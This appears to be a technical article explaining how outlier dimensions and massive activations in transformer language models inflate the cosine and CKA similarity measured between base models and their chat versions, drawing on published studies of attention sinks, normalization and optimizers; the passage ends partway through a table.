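# How outlier dimensions and massive activations inflate the measured similarity between base and chat models

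## What is compared when a base model is set beside its chat version

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To build most of today's assistants, developers first train a *base model* on a very large body of text. They then train the same network further, on much less data, to produce a *chat model* that follows instructions and converses.

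Because the chat model starts from the base model's weights, anyone with access to both can run them on the same text and measure how far their activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) have moved apart. This usually produces a similarity score, which for base and chat pairs is often close to one, the maximum. A handful of very large values, which the chat model inherits, can make up most of the score, so a high score does not show that chat training changed little inside the network. These values are either outlier dimensions, which are large for most tokens, or massive activations, which are extreme on a few.

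### From base model to chat model

A base model is pretrained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so it tends to continue an instruction as if it were any other text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates this with a small open model. Post-training changes this behaviour, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Special markers usually set off the user's turn, and only the tokens of the response count towards the training loss, according to *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models for reasoning. Later stages optimize for preferences or rewards. For instance, direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better of two candidate answers more likely.

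*Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model family with base and Instruct versions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter base model saw 6 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run, while the DPO stage of its Instruct version used about 260,000 preference pairs.

Because the two models have a common starting point, they also share a coordinate system, at least roughly, so subtracting one model's vector from the other's makes sense. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested something close to this by joining the lower layers of one training checkpoint to the upper layers of another with no adapter between them. Every hybrid still produced fluent text. There would be no reason to expect that from two networks trained from separate random starts.

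### The residual stream and its normalization

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. After layer $\ell$ it is

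$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the token's initial embedding and $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer $k$. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so a large value from an early layer can turn up in comparisons at many depths.

The blocks do not receive this vector raw. A normalization step comes first, and in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, that step is RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$:

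$$\bar{x}_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

Doubling the whole vector leaves $\bar{x}$ unchanged, which is one reason to compare directions and ignore lengths. A coordinate that is enormous in the residual stream can be modest when it enters the next block if its gain is small, but a score computed on the raw stream does not include the gains. A single huge coordinate also raises $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, which shrinks every other coordinate entering the block.

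### Probes and steering directions

Much of the practical interest in these vectors comes from two tools, probes and steering directions. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a direction and $b$ sets the threshold, and assigns the input to one class if the result is positive and to the other if it is negative. A *steering direction* is a vector $v$ that one adds, scaled by some multiple, to the residual stream during the computation to see how the output changes. Laubrock, for example, took $v$ as the difference between the mean activations of two classes of text.

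Both tools take labelled data and some care to build, so it would be useful to build them once on the base model and reuse them on the chat model. For a probe to work on both, $w \cdot x$ must stay about the same, which is a requirement on one direction out of a thousand or more.

### Cosine similarity and linear CKA

For a base vector $x$ and a chat vector $y$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

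Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the length of either vector. It changes with the coordinate system and with any constant that a model adds to all its vectors.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a set of $n$ inputs. Stack the base model's vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the chat model's as the rows of $Y$, and subtract from each column its mean. The table $XX^{\top}$ then holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the base model, and $YY^{\top}$ does the same for the chat model. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables, with each written out as one long vector. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought the measure to neural networks, give the equivalent form

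$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Centering removes a constant shift, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out in a survey of such measures. Rotating all of a model's vectors, or multiplying them all by one number, also leaves the score alone.

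The score's invariance to rotation is well justified. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make the score invariant to the rescaling of single coordinates as well. They prove that an index with that further invariance gives the same result for any two representations whose vectors have at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. They also found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance), and they wanted the measure to count this as similarity. The score therefore gives high-variance directions more weight than low-variance ones by design.

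If the two models' vectors start out identical, both scores equal one. If the chat model then changes in a single way, the formulas give the following results.

| Change to every chat vector | Cosine | Linear CKA | Probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled in length | stays at 1 | stays at 1 | right direction, threshold may be off |
| Same vector added | usually falls | stays at 1 | all outputs move by one amount, threshold may be off |
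| Same rotation applied | usually falls | stays at 1 | may fail completely |
| One coordinate rescaled | usually falls | usually falls | depends on the probe's weight for that coordinate |

The rotation row is the awkward one for anybody who reads CKA as a licence to reuse a probe.

### From many vectors to one score

A text yields one vector per token and layer, and somebody has to decide how to boil these down. There are three common routes.

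The most direct is to take the cosine between the two models' vectors for the same token in the same text at the same layer, the *matched-token cosine*, and average it over tokens and then over texts:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}\cos\left(x_{j,t},\,y_{j,t}\right),$$

with $N$ texts of $T_j$ tokens each. This measures how far a typical token's vector has turned. Nothing in it subtracts what all the vectors have in common, so a large component that every token carries in both models enters every term. The average can also bury a change at the positions that matter most. If the position from which the model answers is one of 200 tokens, and its cosine drops from 1 to 0.5 while the rest stay put, $S$ falls by 0.0025.

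Another method is to average each model's vectors over a text and then take the cosine of the two pooled vectors. This suits someone who uses the pooled vector as a summary of the text, as Laubrock did for some of his probes, but it measures something different from the matched-token average. If chat training moved each token's vector in an unrelated direction, those movements largely cancel in the pooled vector, while a component common to all tokens remains. Pooling also gives longer vectors more weight. For example, a text might have 100 tokens, of which 99 have vectors of length 1 in both models and one has a vector of length 1,000 in both. The 99 ordinary vectors add up to a length of at most 99, so the pooled cosine is close to the cosine between the two models' vectors for the remaining token. In the matched-token average, that token would have a weight of only 1/100.

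CKA measures how similarly the two models arrange a set of tokens or texts relative to one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, used it with 200 question-and-answer texts to detect whether one model derives from another. A constant offset doesn't affect the score, because centering removes it, but inputs or directions with very large variance can distort it, and so can too small a sample. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the standard version gives high scores even to unrelated random matrices when dimensions outnumber inputs. For two random matrices with $P$ dimensions and $N$ inputs each, the approximation they cite reduces to $P/(P+N+1)$, or about 0.95 for 4,096 dimensions and 200 inputs. A debiased version gives random data a score near zero.

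Real activations are not random in that sense. The unrelated models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison averaged only 0.24 on 200 texts, which suggests that most of the variance lies in far fewer directions than the number of dimensions. The bias is still a reason to be cautious about scores near one, and Laubrock, who used 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, gives the same warning about his own figures.

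### Two numbers for the same activations

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares a small model's activations at a late layer before and after fine-tuning on a language-inference task. The average cosine between activations at matched tokens was 0.96. For the same tokens and layer, the cosine was only 0.557 when the activations were represented as feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The starting model had already had instruction training, so this is a fine-tuning comparison and not strictly one of base against chat.

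Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.96 are about 16 degrees apart, and the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has length 0.28. The effect of this difference on a probe depends on its direction, which the cosine doesn't measure. If the difference were spread evenly over the 1,152 dimensions of Chopra's model, it would be roughly 0.008 along any given direction and would barely affect most probes. If it were concentrated along the direction that a probe uses, it could be the full 0.28, easily enough to change the probe's classification if true and false statements differ there by a tenth of the vector's length.

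Reusing probes between a base model and its fine-tuned versions has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-2-7B to separate true from false answers. It reached about 80% accuracy on fine-tuned versions of that model, against about 50%, or chance, on unrelated ones. Laubrock found that success depends heavily on token position. In the three model families for which he had checkpoints from every stage, CKA between base and post-trained versions was 0.97 to 0.999 on the tokens of the text but 0.44 to 0.99 at the position where the answer forms. Across all six of his families, probes moved between base and final models with little loss on the text tokens. At the answer position, in the upper third of the network, they lost on average 0.7 to 1.9 units of d′, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, with zero for chance. He also standardized each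 model's activations separately before the test, which removes shifts and changes of scale that could affect a probe reused without that step.

A low CKA score can also mislead. In the Gemma 3 models, CKA on the text tokens fell as low as 0.42 at some layers, but the probes at those layers still transferred. Many of the probes had the maximum score, however, so a small loss would not show.

The effect of steering also depends on what the later layers do with the added vector. In two model families, Laubrock compared the direction that separates true from false negated statements with the direction along which the model's answers varied. The two directions coincided after supervised fine-tuning but not in the base models, even though probes could classify the statements as true or false with perfect accuracy both before and after fine-tuning. No similarity score taken at that one layer would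 have measured this difference.

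## How a few very large values arise, and why fine-tuning keeps them

Pretraining produces very large values in most of the open models that researchers have examined, at fixed coordinates and on predictable tokens, and a chat model can inherit them from its base model. The way these values form suggests which models should have fewer of them.

### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and the mean vector

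While an outlier dimension is large on most tokens, a massive activation is a single value at one coordinate of one token. A text of several thousand tokens may contain only two or four of them. The *mean vector*, which is the average of the activation vectors of all tokens in a corpus, can be long even if no coordinate stands out. For example, a mean of 0.2 in each of 4,096 coordinates gives it a length of 12.8.

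The three are easy to confuse because they overlap. An outlier dimension contributes to the mean vector if it keeps the same sign from token to token, but mostly adds variance if it swings between positive and negative. A massive activation of 2,500 on one token in a text of 4,096 tokens shifts the mean of its coordinate by only 0.6, but gives that coordinate a standard deviation of about 39. Ranking coordinates by variance would therefore put it near the top, even though its values are ordinary on the other 4,095 tokens.

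Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, loosely define a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. The exact threshold hardly matters in practice because massive values are so much larger than the rest.

| Model | Coordinates | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Tokens affected |
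|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | first token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | first token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

The values can exceed 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B, and they hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest value by magnitude averaged 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and −1,278 in LLaMA2-13B, with a standard deviation of 15.

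Sun and colleagues (2024) also looked for outlier dimensions in the two LLaMA2 models, using a criterion from work on model compression. A coordinate qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 6 on more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers, in over 90 of 100 texts. This is looser than the definition above, which requires "most tokens". They found 10 such coordinates in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them carried massive activations.

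That separation does not hold in every model. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-235B-A22B, where coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 on the first token. Coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens, so it is also an outlier dimension. They call outlier dimensions "residual sinks".

### An early feed-forward block writes the values

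Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they are first present after layer 2, and in LLaMA2-13B after layer 4. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the jump in several Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones. For a normalized input vector $h$, a feed-forward block in these families computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\right),$$

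where the three $W$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative.

If SiLU changes its input very little, the block multiplies one linear function of $h$ by another, and the output grows with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues (2026) found this to be roughly so in LLaMA2-7B. For each coordinate $k$ that ends up with a massive activation, the output is approximately

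$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

with $\lambda_k$ a large constant and $s$ a direction that is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates. Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output. Because the coordinates share $s$, they become large together and keep nearly the same ratio to one another.

The first token ends up near this direction because a token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. With no earlier tokens, the attention block reduces to the same linear map in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines end up near this direction for a similar reason, as they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

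Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption about SiLU. They compared the first token's values before and after SiLU in six models. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B, but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B, so SiLU changes the values a great deal in the latter two models.

They attribute the massive activations to a single coordinate of the block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 on the first token of a test sequence while every other coordinate stayed below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, the output had massive activations if they put the largest number at coordinate 894, but not if they put it at coordinate 0 or 1742. They also prove that as one input coordinate grows, the output approaches a fixed vector times the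 square of that coordinate. For coordinate 894, almost all of this fixed vector comes from one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, whose few large entries are at the coordinates where the massive activations appear.

In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input along one direction. They differ on how the gate behaves and on whether that direction is essentially a single coordinate. Mao and colleagues leave open why pretraining singles out that coordinate.

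Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute the very large values partly to the normalization step just before the feed-forward block. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector was concentrated on coordinates with large RMSNorm gains, so normalization enlarged it more than the other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward block then did most of the amplifying. This is compatible with the result for coordinate 894, whose value of 8.8 is also post-normalization.

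### From the residual stream to the attention sink

Once the values are in the residual stream, they change very little through most of the network's depth. Sun and colleagues (2026) report that the middle blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector kept nearly the same length and direction across layers and across inputs.

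The next blocks receive this vector after normalization, which leaves little of the token's own content. In LLaMA2-7B, the two values of about 2,557 and 1,507 give the first token's vector a root mean square of about 46. Ignoring the normalization gains, those coordinates enter the next block at about 55 and 32, while a coordinate of 0.2 enters at 0.004, so the block effectively receives a vector with two nonzero entries. Because the ratio between these entries is almost fixed, every token with massive activations gives the block nearly the same input.

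This makes the token easy for attention heads to attend to. Each head computes a *query* from the current token and a *key* from every token it can attend to. It then applies the softmax function to the inner products of the query with the keys, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Because this token's input is nearly constant, its key is too. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to that key than to the others, so most of the attention goes to a token that carries little meaning. This pattern is called an *attention sink*, and the token is called a sink token.

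Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, report that in popular models such as Llama, up to 98% of heads attend most to the first token. They attribute this to the softmax. A head with nothing relevant to retrieve must still distribute a total weight of one, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. They added 1 to the softmax's denominator so that the weights could sum to less than one. In a small GPT-2 model, this cut the first token's share of all attention from 46% to 4%.

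However, attention sinks do not depend entirely on massive activations. When Mao and colleagues forced coordinate 894 of the first token to a strongly negative value in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the massive activations vanished, but the first token still received a 0.46 share of attention in the next layer, down from 0.89.

Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign, which returns the residual stream to its normal range. This happens at layer 31 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B and at the last feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B. A comparison of base and chat activations at a middle layer will therefore include the massive activations, while one after the final layer will largely exclude them.

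### Whether the model needs them

Researchers disagree about whether the large values are a side effect of the architecture or do something useful. Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations are a side effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, varying one component at a time. The standard *pre-norm* design, which normalizes only the input to each block, gave a peak value of 3,818. Adding a second normalization to each block's output reduced the peak to 520. Attention sinks were about as common as before, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8.

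The type of feed-forward block mattered less than one might expect, given that the block writes the values. The peak was still 688 when a single linear layer replaced the block, and 637 when more attention did. In those models the values built up over several layers.

Qiu and colleagues think models use the large values to scale down the rest of the vector, since one huge coordinate shrinks all the others during normalization. The normalization gains in their models fit this reading. In one large model, the gain on outlier coordinate 304 fell as low as 0.004, while most others stayed near 1. At that gain, the next block receives the coordinate at about 1/250 of its relative size in the residual stream.

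They also trained 2-billion-parameter models while directly suppressing the large values. Capping activations at 100 or less made training diverge. Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, a function that treats each coordinate separately, reduced the peak value from 6,000 to 73 but raised the training loss by 0.259, a large increase.

Sun and colleagues (2026) also replaced normalization with DynamicTanh, with almost no change in perplexity (10.0 against 10.1). Learning rates may explain part of the conflict with Qiu and colleagues' result. DynamicTanh diverged at the high learning rate Qiu and colleagues used for their baseline, so they compared a DynamicTanh model trained at a lower rate with a standard model trained at the high rate. Sun and colleagues trained their baseline at a lower rate than the one at which DynamicTanh converged for Qiu and colleagues. The two studies also used models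 of different sizes.

Even if the rescaling is useful, a model can get it in other ways. Qiu and colleagues added a small learned gate after each normalization, which can scale coordinates down directly. In a model that already had gated attention, this reduced the peak value from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, also argues that massive activations serve a function, based on a different experiment. It gave models a separate stream for the final answer, which should make massive activations unnecessary if they arise because one residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the answer. In models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, the outlier reappeared in the answer stream. At 290 million, it was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average token.

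This is fairly weak evidence about massive activations. The largest coordinate in the answer stream had an average magnitude only 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in the standard model. Normalizing the queries and keys lowered the ratio to 6.8 at about the same perplexity, and also removed the concentration on the first token. In the standard model of that size, the outlier was about equally large on the first token and elsewhere, so this report classes it as an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation.

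### The optimizer and outlier dimensions

Large values line up with single coordinates, which is odd because a model's matrices would work equally well if rotated along with the residual stream. However, normalization applies a separate gain to each coordinate, and Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, also treats coordinates individually.

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step size. Parameters with small recent gradients therefore get relatively large steps. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes no such adjustment, and rotating the coordinates does not affect it. Kaul and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the outliers, partly because the largest weights in their models belonged to the same coordinates as the outliers.

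To test this, they trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters using different optimizers. One was their own OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam and rotates the result back. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few values are extreme. All the models in the table used the modified softmax and a version of RMSNorm that applies the same gain to every coordinate.

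| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (uses only the squared gradients) | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long, so their perplexities are not comparable with the rest. OrthoAdam is the most informative case because it differs from Adam only in the coordinate system and nearly matches Adam's perplexity.

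But the optimizer doesn't fully explain the outliers. With OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 323. With OrthoAdam and the usual RMSNorm, which has a separate gain for each coordinate, it was 381, higher than the 230 with Adam and the same normalization. The outliers disappeared only when Kaul and colleagues changed the optimizer, the softmax and the normalization together. Qiu and colleagues obtained much smaller activations while still using Adam.

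A longer run of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 supports the distinction between massive activations and outlier dimensions. The modified softmax alone cut the kurtosis of the first token from 515 to 175 and left the other tokens at about 140. OrthoAdam alone cut the kurtosis of the other tokens from 142 to 20 but only lowered the first token's to 446. This suggests that attention causes much of the extreme size on the first token, while Adam contributes more to the coordinates that are large on every token. In a Llama-style model of the same size, though, OrthoAdam alone changed nothing, and the largest model in these experiments had only 1.4 billion parameters.

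### What fine-tuning keeps

Chat training is likely to preserve the large values. Weights in one or two early blocks produce the massive activations, mainly in response to a token's position, which doesn't depend on the training text. Later layers also rely on these activations. Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero ruins its predictions, so an update that removed them would sharply raise the training loss.

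Evidence on where massive activations occur also suggests that fine-tuning keeps them. Sun and colleagues (2024) found them in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-Chat on the same kinds of token: the first token and the first period or newline. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. It was fine-tuned from the chat model Vicuna, which was itself fine-tuned from LLaMA2-7B. After both rounds of fine-tuning, including one on image data, the massive activations are still at coordinates 1415 and 2533 and emerge at layer 2, as before. In the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, the coordinates are 2100 and 4743, as in LLaMA2-13B. This evidence consists mainly of plots of individual activations, so it establishes the values' locations better than their sizes.

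Fine-tuning can change which tokens have massive activations. In LLaVA, which is built on LLaMA2-7B, some image-patch tokens, usually from the background, have large values at the same two coordinates as the first token, although LLaMA2-7B saw no image tokens in pretraining. Chat training also introduces unfamiliar tokens, especially the markers around each dialogue turn, and anyone comparing a base model with its chat version should check whether those tokens have acquired massive activations too.

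For a base model and its direct successor, the most useful numbers come from Kaul and colleagues, who compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the first token receives the most attention | 95.45% | 95.53% |
| Share of all attention that goes to the first token | 73.49% | 70.13% |
| Kurtosis of the first token | 1,227 | 1,228 |
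| Average kurtosis | 55 | 69 |

The near-identical first-token kurtosis figures for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a few coordinates dominate that token in about the same proportions after fine-tuning as before. The figures do not identify those coordinates or show that the massive activations kept their size, because kurtosis depends on the proportions between coordinates. For example, if two coordinates dominate a 4,096-dimensional vector with the values that LLaMA2-7B has on its first token, the kurtosis is about 2,530, and it stays there if both values double.

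The average kurtosis rose by a quarter. The first token did not change, so the increase must come from other tokens, which suggests that instruction training made outlier dimensions somewhat more prominent. This evidence comes from only one pair of models, with one value for each.

Results from pretraining also suggest that the size of massive activations can vary without much effect. When Sun and colleagues (2026) trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, its peak activation was 1,848 instead of 3,818, although the model predicted text better. Without weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the peak exceeded 12,000 and perplexity was slightly worse. Once a value is large enough to dominate its token's vector, normalization removes most of the effect of further growth. A chat model could therefore keep the same coordinates and attention sinks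 even if the values were rather different in size.

Kaul and colleagues also looked at small GPT-2 models after instruction tuning. First-token kurtosis was 565 in a standard model and 3.0 in one with their modified softmax and optimizer. Instruction tuning evidently need not introduce large values into a model that lacks them, at least with these modifications.

### Designs with smaller values

Some newer architectures give heads an alternative to the attention sink. *Gated attention* multiplies a head's output by a factor that depends on the current token, so the head can contribute almost nothing without putting most of its attention on a sink token. *Linear attention* drops the softmax, so its weights need not sum to one. *Hybrid* models use linear attention in most layers and ordinary attention in the rest. Qiu and colleagues recorded the largest activations in 2-billion-parameter models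 that differed in these respects.

| Design | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6,000 |
| Ordinary attention with gating | 2,800 |
| Hybrid, one ordinary layer to three linear | 1,800 |
| Hybrid with gating | 1,100 |
| Linear attention only | 510 |
| Linear attention with gated normalization | 110 |

In experiments by Sun and colleagues (2026), gates that depended on the current hidden vector nearly eliminated massive activations. Strong attention sinks remained when the gates were fixed or depended only on a token's position or initial embedding.

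Among released models, Qwen3-Next uses gated attention and has no prominent massive activations, with values peaking at only 38.5. GPT-OSS has no massive activations on its real tokens either, because each attention head has a built-in learned sink. DeepSeek-V3 still has attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions.

Base and chat versions of these newer designs should therefore share fewer of the very large values that dominate the first token and the delimiters, so similarity scores from pooled vectors and CKA that include those tokens should be less inflated. This is inferred from the mechanism, not measured on base and chat pairs. Averages over all tokens may benefit less, because Qiu and colleagues found that outlier dimensions persist in Qwen3-Next, at coordinate 1572, and in GPT-OSS. Gated attention also does not guarantee small values. One of their hybrid models, with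 24.6 billion parameters and gated attention, still reached a peak of 1,960, and its coordinate 304 was large on every token.

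## How shared large values push cosine similarity towards one

If two vectors have the same large value at the same coordinate, the dot product in their cosine similarity includes the square of that value. This can bring the score close to one even when the vectors differ at every other coordinate. The size of the effect depends on whether the large values occur on every token or only on a few, and on whether the vectors are pooled before the comparison.

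### The contribution of each coordinate

The inner product is a sum, so the cosine is a sum too, with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{x_i\,y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

For example, $x = (100, 1, -1, 2)$ and $y = (100, -1, 1, -2)$ are opposites in their last three coordinates. Their inner product is 10,000 − 6 = 9,994 and each has a squared length of 10,006, so their cosine similarity is 0.9988. The first coordinate contributes 0.9994 and the other three together contribute −0.0006. Without the first coordinate, the cosine similarity is −1. A probe that classified by the sign of the fourth coordinate would put these two vectors in opposite classes.

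### A shared component and a remainder

The large part may also extend over several coordinates, or be a long mean vector in which no coordinate stands out. To cover all these cases, write the two models' vectors for a token as $x = c + a$ and $y = c + b$, where $c$ is the shared large component and $a$ and $b$ are the remainders. Suppose that

- $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular to $c$ and equally long,
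- the squared length of $c$ is $R$ times that of either remainder, and
- the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is $r$.

If the remainders have length 1, then $x \cdot y = R + r$ and both vectors have squared length $R + 1$, which gives

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{R + r}{R + 1}.$$

| $R$ | Remainders unrelated ($r = 0$) | Half aligned ($r = 0.5$) | Identical ($r = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
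| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |

Two vectors can therefore have a cosine of 0.96, the value Chopra found at matched tokens, even if their remainders are orthogonal, provided that $R$ is 24. This requires a shared component only about five times as long as the remainder. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates with typical values of 0.2, a single coordinate of 63 would be enough. On the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations give an $R$ above 50,000 if typical values are again 0.2. The cosine would then exceed 0.9999 even if the remainders pointed in opposite directions.

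Chopra did not measure $R$, so the 0.96 may or may not be inflated. But the formula does change how small movements near one should be read. It can be rearranged as

$$1 - \cos(x,y) = \frac{1 - r}{R + 1},$$

so the shared component divides the disagreement between the remainders by $R + 1$. When Chopra fine-tuned the model on WildJailbreak, a safety dataset, the cosine at layer 22 fell from 0.984 to 0.980 during training. That looks negligible, but the distance from one grew by a quarter, and if $R$ stayed the same, so did the disagreement between the remainders.

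The formula assumes that the shared component is equally long in both models. If it were twice as long in the chat model, the cosine for $R = 24$ and $r = 0$ would rise from 0.96 to about 0.975, because the remainder would make up a smaller share of the chat vector. A change in the size of the large values can therefore make two models look more alike.

The effect of large values on cosine similarity depends on their position. In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) prove that adding a number to the same coordinate of any two vectors drives their cosine to 1 as the number grows, while adding it to a different coordinate in each vector drives the cosine to 0. In SigLIP, an image encoder, the tokens with the largest activations had an average cosine of 0.89 across different images, compared with 0.26 for ordinary tokens.

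Large values can also lower a similarity score. If only one of the two models has the large component, the cosine becomes $r/\sqrt{R+1}$, which is at most 0.2 for $R = 24$. Fine-tuning can cause this. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, studied a version of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned to transcribe speech. The first token was already an attention sink before fine-tuning, but some later tokens, including the markers around the audio and video, became sinks only during fine-tuning. These new sinks had massive activations at the same coordinates as the first token and pointed in nearly the same direction, roughly perpendicular to ordinary tokens. The cosine between such a token's vectors before and after fine-tuning should be near zero, even if the other components hardly changed. The markers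 in a chat template could change in the same way.

### Raising the average and driving the variation

The coordinate-by-coordinate analysis comes from *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021), which calls outlier dimensions "rogue dimensions". Earlier work had found that transformers are highly anisotropic, meaning that even randomly chosen words have similar vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether this similarity came from the whole vector or from a few coordinates.

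"All Bark and No Bite" (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) ran about 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. It then drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from each layer and averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine. These averages add up to the mean cosine, so dividing a coordinate's average by the mean cosine gives its share.

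In a second test, they removed the coordinates with the largest shares and recomputed the cosine for the same pairs. The squared correlation between the old and new values, $r^2$, shows how much of the variation in the full cosine the remaining coordinates can explain. (This is a different $r$ from the one in the formula above.)

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | $r^2$ without top one | $r^2$ without top three |
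|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
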